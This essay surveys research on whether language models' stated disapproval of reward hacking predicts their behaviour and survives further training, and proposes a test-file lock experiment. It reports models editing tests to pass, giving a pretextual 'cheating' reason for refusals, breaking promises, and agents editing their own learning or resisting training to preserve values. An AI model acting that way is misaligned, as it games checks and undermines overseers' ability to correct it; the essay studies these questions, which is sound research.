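In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied whether models act on the preferences they state. They asked five leading models to choose between 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time, and also to rank the recipients directly. The two methods produced similar rankings, with correlations of about 0.91, so the models' answers were at least consistent.

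The researchers then looked for effects in separate conversations. When a simulated user asked where to give money, all five models recommended the recipients they preferred, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. They also refused more often to advise on recipients they liked less. Nobody had told the models to act on their preferences, but the request acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to.

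To test whether models try harder for recipients they prefer, the researchers gave them reading questions and said that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. The researchers detected no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but the experiment was too small to detect a modest one.

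Some models refused to answer the reading questions and said that helping would be cheating. One of them gave this reason more often when the money would go to a recipient it liked less. Slama and colleagues conclude that models sometimes cite cheating when the real reason seems to be their preference about the recipient. A model that says it objects to cheating may therefore have a different reason for refusing.

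*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar gap in seven other models. Their choices among countries, animals, religions and policies were so consistent that a single ranking predicted new choices with 94% accuracy on average. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, which seems to describe the same project, explains that the researchers then used these preferences in a competition to test whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. As the first paper's title suggests, consistent preferences didn't reliably become incentives.

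Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. Training a model to be helpful may override its other preferences when someone gives it a task, so a model could really dislike reward hacking and still do it to finish a programming task. Or the preferences may be shallow associations that show up mainly when the model talks, in which case it may have little dislike to override. The researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a model would do after more thought.

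### Models that press a stop button

A larger project, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), measured what models seem to find good or bad for themselves in several independent ways, including their choices, their reports about themselves and the tone of their answers. It also scored different kinds of interaction, with zero separating good from bad. Coding and debugging scored +0.70, helping with deception or fraud scored −1.13, and users' attempts to get round the model's safety rules scored −1.63. When models were given a stop button, they tended to end the interactions that scored badly.

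Pressing a stop button is better evidence than a complaint because it is an action. But the button gets the model away from a user or a task, and doesn't restrain what the model would do later. The deception score also concerns users' requests for help with deception, which may have little to do with how a model regards cheating it started on its own.

*Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of this and similar research, notes that the project aimed to measure the "felt" quality of experience rather than abstract preference, while remaining agnostic about whether the models are conscious. This uncertainty matters less here than it would in an argument about welfare, because a model's choices are more relevant to whether it wants to stop hacking than whether it feels anything.

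The same researchers created something close to Byrnes's button for language models. They searched for text and images that a model would choose over almost anything else, which they called "euphorics". One text, written for the Qwen 2.5 72B model, describes sunlight, fresh bread and the hand of a loved one. The Center for AI Safety reports that in contrived comparisons, models chose such a text over saving a human life. Gioino (2026) reports in *Fortune* that models came to pick the euphoric option most of the time, and that they complied more with requests when promised further exposure.

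These models behave somewhat like Byrnes's agent, which will work for presses of its reward button. They ought to be more likely than that agent to object to their own reward-seeking, because they have learned from human writing what people think of someone who puts a drug before a life. A researcher could test this by offering them a filter that removes euphorics from their inputs, before they have seen any. If a model had denounced drugs and then declined the filter, it would be hard to describe it as an unwilling addict.

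### Three levels of evidence

Stated disapproval is the weakest level of evidence. Researchers have shown many times that models can say reward hacking is wrong. But a model gives up nothing by saying so, its statements are often flattering, and training can easily produce or reverse them, as the documents in *Shallow Beliefs* showed.

It would be much better evidence if a model gave up something it otherwise pursues, such as time or a higher score, to prevent its own later hacking. None of the studies described here tested this, though the stop button comes closest.

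The strongest evidence would be a model that keeps to its choice when reward is at stake. The late o3 checkpoint's broken promises are discouraging, but it had made them to get access to a tool and had no way to make them binding. We don't know what it would have done if offered a binding restriction beforehand.

### An experiment with a lock on the tests

An experimenter could offer a way to prevent hacking to a model that already hacks. Suppose the model faces 100 programming tasks and can pass 55 honestly, or 90 if it edits the tests on another 35. Before it starts, it can make the test files read-only for the whole session, which means giving up as many as 35 passes. The experimenter could vary this loss by changing how many tasks are impossible to do honestly, and see how large it has to be before the model stops choosing to lock the files.

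The model would first need to know that it is likely to hack. Suppose it would give up one pass to prevent five hacks, and using the lock means giving up five passes. If it predicts that it will hack ten times, it would give up only two passes for the lock, so it declines. If it learns from its record that it will probably hack 35 times, it would give up seven, so it accepts. The experimenter should therefore show the model its record before offering the lock.

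A single acceptance could have several causes, so the experiment would need some variations.

| Variation | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The model learns that the lock doesn't work | Whether it picks any option that sounds responsible |
| The lock applies to a different model's session | Whether it cares about its own hacking in particular |
| Documents teach it that the grader rewards, or penalises, choosing the lock | Whether it is seeking approval |
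| The offer comes after an honest attempt has failed | Whether its preference reverses under temptation |

The first of these follows Ainslie's experiment, in which the pigeons that had learned to commit themselves stopped pecking the key when it had no effect. The third, which adapts the method of Højmark and colleagues, is probably the most important, because a model that chooses the lock only when it expects the grader to favor that choice is still seeking reward.

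To reach the highest level, the experimenter would let the model reverse its choice. Halfway through the session, when the model has failed a task several times and could pass by editing the tests, a message would tell it that it can unlock the files. A model that refuses has kept to its choice when reward was available. One that accepts resembles the woman with the electrode, who begged for limits on her stimulator and then demanded it back. Even accepting would suggest that the model had a preference in advance but couldn't maintain it.

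Even a model that refused the key might only want to avoid hacking, without caring whether it was tempted. To test this, the experimenter could offer further training that would remove the tendency to hack without affecting the model's skills. A model that prefers this training to a free lock on every session seems to want the tendency gone, provided that the same variations have ruled out approval-seeking.

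An imitated attitude might pass some of these tests. Models' training data includes the story of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely, and models may have learned that a thoughtful character would accept the lock. Requiring a model to give up 35 passes for the lock makes the test stronger, because that is harder than talking like such a character. If a model kept giving up passes when no grader could see the choice and in situations that didn't resemble any familiar story, it would matter much less whether it had begun by imitating people.

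## Whether such a preference would survive further training

Suppose a model passed all of these tests and its developers then resumed training it with reward. Whether its dislike of reward-seeking lasted would depend on how the model learns and on whether it kept seeking reward.

### What a few presses do to a dislike

Byrnes's button agent is the simpler case. Suppose it has come to dislike button presses and values a press at −1. With a reward of 1 and a step size of one half, as before, the first press raises that value to 0 and the second raises it to 0.5, so the agent then prefers a press to nothing.

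The learning rule doesn't depend on why the agent disliked presses. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes distinguishes learning that updates an agent's beliefs from learning that updates its desires. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a belief but wants the same things as before. So the button agent could remember every argument against the button and still come to want it pressed.

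A dislike that depends on something else the agent wants is harder to remove. In the earlier example, the agent objected to pressing because it would lose an afternoon's work worth 6. Raising the value of a press from −1 to 1 doesn't remove this objection as long as the reward from working keeps its value at 6. The agent works out its objection each time it plans, so it has no stored dislike that repeated presses could weaken.

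### How avoidance protects a dislike

An agent that values a press at −1 and doing nothing at 0 will avoid pressing if it can. It then receives no reward that could correct the −1, so the dislike can last indefinitely.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) analyses this asymmetry, which psychologists call the hot stove effect. Someone who overrates a restaurant goes back and discovers the mistake, but someone who underrates it stays away and never does. The effect also occurs when a learner merely tries an option less often after bad results. In one of Denrell's examples, a learner tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average result was good but only once more if it was bad. The option's true average value is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner's final estimate averages −0.141, and about 59% of such learners end with an estimate below zero.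 The bias disappears with enough trials, so an agent that pressed less often but never stopped would probably lose its dislike eventually.

Many training methods make the agent try things it wouldn't choose. If forced presses replace 1% of the agent's choices, it will get about ten presses in 1,000 choices. Two are enough to raise the value to 0.5, after which the agent seeks presses without being forced. The chance of getting fewer than two in those 1,000 choices is about one in 2,000.

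Avoidance preserves fears in a similar way. According to the review *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, animals that keep avoiding a harmless signal get fewer chances to learn that it is harmless. But forcing them to face it may not end the avoidance for good. Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, taught volunteers to cancel an electric shock by clicking a red button whenever a lamp turned blue. They then removed both the button and the shocks. The volunteers' fear rose sharply, then faded as no shocks came. When the experimenters brought the button back, the volunteers started clicking it again, even though there were still no shocks.

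So an agent could stop rating presses as bad and still avoid them out of habit, at least if it stores habits separately from values and gives up little by avoiding them. An observer who saw only the avoidance might think the dislike had survived. Such habits can also fade. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that kept jumping a barrier for many trials after the shocks had stopped. After 270 trials, they were again waiting past the time when the shock used to come.

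Byrnes thinks people explore a good deal without being forced to. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he writes that moving house, changing jobs and falling in love "shake the jar", so people try many ways of living and find out which suit them. He thinks desires mostly keep changing throughout life, though he accepts that some childhood phobias get stuck. An agent that did varied work might likewise have its reward button pressed now and then without seeking it.

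An agent might also avoid button presses because it foresees what they would do to it. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". It doesn't require disliking the experience, since someone may refuse a first cigarette because they expect to enjoy it. This avoidance is probably more robust than the ordinary kind, because the agent can recognise new situations that would lead to a press and stay out of them. It still fails if the programmers can press the button whenever they like.

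### When reward keeps renewing the dislike

The calculation so far assumes that each press brings a total reward of 1. But an agent with Approval Reward might also get a reward of −2 whenever it thought of itself as craving the button. If every press prompted that thought, the total would be −1. The value of a press would then stay at −1 however many presses the agent received, so further training would maintain the dislike.

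If nobody ever finds out about a man's secret cigarettes, he might be expected to learn that they bring no disapproval and stop feeling ashamed. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes proposes an explanation for why the shame persists, using compassion as his example. He imagines an all-powerful being offering him a bubble tea for his spouse if he lets it vaporise a planet of happy aliens. He would never meet the aliens and nobody would ever know, but he would refuse because the thought of their suffering is unpleasant.

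He suggests that the brain learns to recognise other people from their faces, voices and touch, and updates what it has learned only when people are present. When no one is there, thoughts about others still trigger the learned reaction, but experience doesn't correct it. If shame works the same way, smoking in private wouldn't wear it away. This is still a hypothesis about the brain, and programmers would have to build something similar into an artificial agent.

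### What policy-gradient training selects

A language model trained by a policy-gradient method may have no stored value that reward could raise from −1 to 0.5. Whether its disapproval of its own reward-seeking survives further training depends on what the disapproval makes it do. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on Redwood Research's blog, argues that training selects a motive to the extent that the motive leads to behavior that gets it selected. The result also depends on which motives were likely before training began.

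If disapproval lowers reward, training works against it. Suppose a model can pass a task only by editing the tests, and its disapproval holds it back 95% of the time. In the one-parameter policy used earlier for the trash robot, θ then starts at about −3. Editing the tests earns a reward of 1. An honest failure earns 0, so it doesn't change θ. With a step size of 1, four successful edits raise the chance of editing the tests from 5% to 11%, 24%, 40% and then 55%. Those four edits take about 37 attempts on average.

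Further training could leave the model's disapproval in place but weaken its effect on behavior, so that the model still judges hacking to be wrong and does it anyway. The o3 model that METR questioned could be an example, although its disapproval may never have held it back.

If a model's disapproval of its reward-seeking never affects its behavior, reward will not strengthen or weaken that disapproval on average. Suppose a model privately disapproves in a random half of its attempts and scores equally well in both halves. Reward will then strengthen both kinds of attempt about equally. The disapproval could still drift by chance, or change as a side effect of training that alters the same part of the network for other reasons. But it could also persist alongside the reward-seeking for a long time.

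If disapproval of hacking raises reward, training strengthens it. This could happen when a grader reliably catches and penalises hacks, so that a model that dislikes hacking scores better. It could also happen when the grader rewards the model just for saying it dislikes hacking. Training may then strengthen only the habit of saying so, and an experimenter would need something like the lock on the tests to tell the difference.

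The same attitude can raise reward on one task and lower it on another. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training that discouraged refusals of harmful requests only if the requests began with a certain line, which became an arbitrary trigger for compliance. Similarly, a model might stop objecting to hacking in programming sessions but still object to it everywhere else. But Turner suggests that every task in a varied training programme may strengthen thoughts about reward, while thoughts about a particular task are strengthened only by that task. If so, nearly all of the training would strengthen the motive the model disapproves of.

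A policy-gradient learner can also keep its disapproval of an act by never trying it. Jose and Stastny trained their model with GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If every answer is an honest failure, none scores above average and the model doesn't change. But this works only if the model almost never hacks. If the method sampled eight answers to each of their 103 problems and the model hacked in 1% of them, one pass through the problems would produce about eight hacks for training to strengthen.

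*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives some evidence of how much this starting tendency matters. Only two of eight models learned to hack when trained in an environment that rewarded it. The researchers then took models that had not learned to hack and fine-tuned them on data that included some hacks before training them with reward. Some of these models learned to hack, and a few gave up correct solutions in favour of hacking. Nothing suggests that the resistant models disliked hacking, but a dislike that kept a model from trying to hack could also keep it from learning to, and a few examples of hacking could undo that effect.

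The selection principle covers only part of what shapes an AI's motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later essay, says that this model leaves out more concrete ways in which motives can arise. The essay also counts influence during deployment among the outcomes that matter. If developers trained several versions of an AI and released the one that disapproved of hacking, the disapproval could persist even though it had reduced that version's reward.

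### Avoiding the button to keep one's values

Turner argues that an agent with settled values would avoid its own reward button in order to keep those values. The trash robot, for example, cares about putting trash away. If it understands that pressing the button would make it more inclined to press it again, it can predict that it would later spend its time pressing the button and leave the trash on the floor. It judges that future by its present concern for trash, so it doesn't press. Turner thinks most people avoid wireheading for a similar reason, because they care about things such as their dogs and would stop looking after them if they wireheaded.

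The robot has to care about trash and understand the effects of pressing the button before it gets near it. If it pressed the button by accident early in training, the reward would strengthen button-pressing before the robot had learned to care about trash. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

Turner's robot is protecting itself from a desire it doesn't yet have. An agent that already wants presses and dislikes wanting them is in a more awkward position, because both attitudes are among its current values. It has reason to protect the dislike from further presses and the desire from anyone who offers to remove it. The argument for keeping one's values doesn't determine which of the two the agent should give up.

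Byrnes thinks the outcome is hard to predict because it depends on how the agent's learned values apply to situations it has never experienced. Experience would soon correct a mistaken liking for other red buttons. But if the agent rewrites its own learning process, there may be no correction, so the outcome depends on how the agent valued the rewrite beforehand.

Suppose the agent can permanently stop its desires from updating. If it does so while it values a press at −1, it will always dislike pressing the button. If it gets the chance only after two presses, it may lock in a value of 0.5 and keep wanting to press. Two agents with the same reward function could therefore make the same choice for the same reason and end up with opposite permanent preferences about reward-seeking.

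In a comment on *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes says that future AIs of the kind he has in mind will almost certainly have a model of their own values and prefer to keep those values stable, even when changing them would bring more reward. But an agent can dislike something without wanting to go on disliking it. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* imagines walking to work through a passage that smells terrible, and says he would be happy to wear a mask that stopped him from noticing the smell.

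An agent might dislike its reward-seeking in the sense that noticing it feels unpleasant. It could then welcome an edit that removed the unpleasantness and left the reward-seeking in place. If the agent instead wants not to be a reward-seeker next year, it will foresee that the edit makes it more likely to still be one, and will refuse the edit. Only this second kind of preference gives the agent a reason to protect the preference from training.

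### Updating desires too much or too little

Developers have to decide how long to let reward change what an agent wants. Byrnes argues that both continuing the updates and stopping them are dangerous. If the updates continue, the agent's desires fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, a capable enough agent might kidnap people's families to force them to approve. The updates would also weaken any dislike of reward-seeking that might have held the agent back.

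Stopping the updates would preserve the dislike, along with everything else the agent wanted at that moment. The agent's final desires would then depend on which ones it learned first, and perhaps on the random numbers used in its training. Byrnes calls this problem "path-dependence" and considers it the smaller one.

The larger problem is that as the agent keeps learning about the world, the concepts its desires refer to change in meaning. Suppose its developers make a strong dislike of "seeking reward" permanent. The agent may have learned the phrase from examples of editing tests and flattering graders. Later it has to decide whether the phrase also covers earning money for a charity, or doing good work because a user will be pleased. If it decides that responding to any feedback is a form of reward-seeking, it may ignore corrections that its developers badly want it to accept. Byrnes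 thinks a person in an unfamiliar case can consult their social instincts again, while an agent without them might decide almost at random.

One reader objected that today's language models already reason quite well about unfamiliar moral questions. Byrnes agreed that they are basically fine, mainly because they learned from human writing. He expects this influence to weaken as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, and he expects a later kind of AI that doesn't imitate people at all.

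Byrnes thinks switching off all updates after a fixed time is too crude, and he prefers to block only some of them. Programmers might insert a desire by hand and prevent any other from becoming as strong, or the agent might choose which changes to prevent. He offers no solution to the dilemma. Another commenter pointed out that an agent can have both problems at once, so finding the right amount of updating wouldn't be enough.

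### Other ways to lose the dislike

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read et al., 2018) distinguishes four ways an agent's goals can change. The table applies each to an agent that dislikes its reward-seeking.

| Kind of change | Example from Herd and colleagues | How the agent might lose the dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift: learning changes what it wants | A person learns to like mushrooms | Presses raise their own value from −1 to 0.5 |
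| Representation drift: learning changes how it interprets the world | Someone decides that cows count as pets and should have the same protection | It stops classing its own conduct as reward-seeking |
| Motivation hacking: it edits its own motives | Someone accepts an implant that produces constant ecstasy | It deletes the dislike and keeps the desire |
| Representation hacking: it arranges to perceive success | An agent that values bunnies simulates them and stops caring for real ones | It builds a record that shows no reward-seeking and consults only that |

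Representation drift is easy to overlook because the agent would still sincerely say that it disliked reward-seeking. It would no longer recognize its own behavior as reward-seeking, much as many people who disapprove of gossip don't think of their own conversations as gossip.

Herd and colleagues argue that preventing one kind of change tends to make another more likely. Designers can stop motivation drift by fixing the agent's goals in its code, but then a change in how the agent understands those goals can do more damage. People are partly protected from such changes because they come to value the things that serve their original goals. A Christian who helps the poor to get to heaven may go on helping them after she loses her faith. Similarly, an agent that disliked reward-seeking because it harmed users might still dislike it after it stopped believing that users were harmed. But the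 same process causes motivation drift, because it lets rewarded actions make new things attractive.

An agent that judged every plan by its predicted results, using its present goals, should avoid motivation hacking, as Everitt and colleagues also concluded. Herd and colleagues accept this in principle, but doubt that an agent could do so much prediction for every thought. They suggest that it might choose its thoughts by quick habit and save full prediction for actions, especially changes to itself. The agent would then fully consider its dislike of reward-seeking when somebody offered to remove that dislike, but the dislike might have little effect on the many small decisions that lead to a hack.

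### Control over the process

An agent with access to its own code could keep its dislike without avoiding presses. Byrnes mentions that it could lower its own learning rate, or build a copy of itself that updates differently. It could also inspect each change to its desires and cancel the ones it didn't want. It could then accept a press, gain whatever benefit the press offered, and leave the value at −1. Researchers have already seen language models act to preserve their existing preferences.

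Byrnes expects such resistance by default in agents that care about the distant future, but he doesn't think it is inevitable. Teenagers sometimes tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative, yet many adults are glad their desires have changed. He would like an AI to be happy that people are editing its desires or, failing that, to be unable to stop them. He would also like the editing to be mostly finished before the AI can do anything large and irreversible.

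An agent that disliked its reward-seeking might welcome some of these edits and resist others. It could accept a procedure that removed its desire for presses but try to escape another month of training in which presses rewarded its work. Developers who saw only the second response might conclude that it was protecting its reward-seeking, when it was trying to avoid becoming more of a reward-seeker.

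The order of events therefore matters. A dislike that forms before the first press can stop the agent from ever pressing, but one that forms after three presses has to compete with a desire already worth 0.875 and may never influence a choice. Language models learn of human disapproval of cheating before they receive any reward, which favours the dislike. But their developers then make them attempt thousands of tasks, and the models can't decline the updates.

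Whether the dislike survives also depends on when the agent stops learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, observe that most deployed reinforcement-learning systems stop learning when training ends and start again only when their performance drops and somebody retrains them. In such a system, any dislike left at the end of training would last until the next round. Behdin and colleagues argue that deployed agents should never stop learning. If developers follow that advice, a dislike that lowers the agent's reward could be corrected at any time while the agent is in use.
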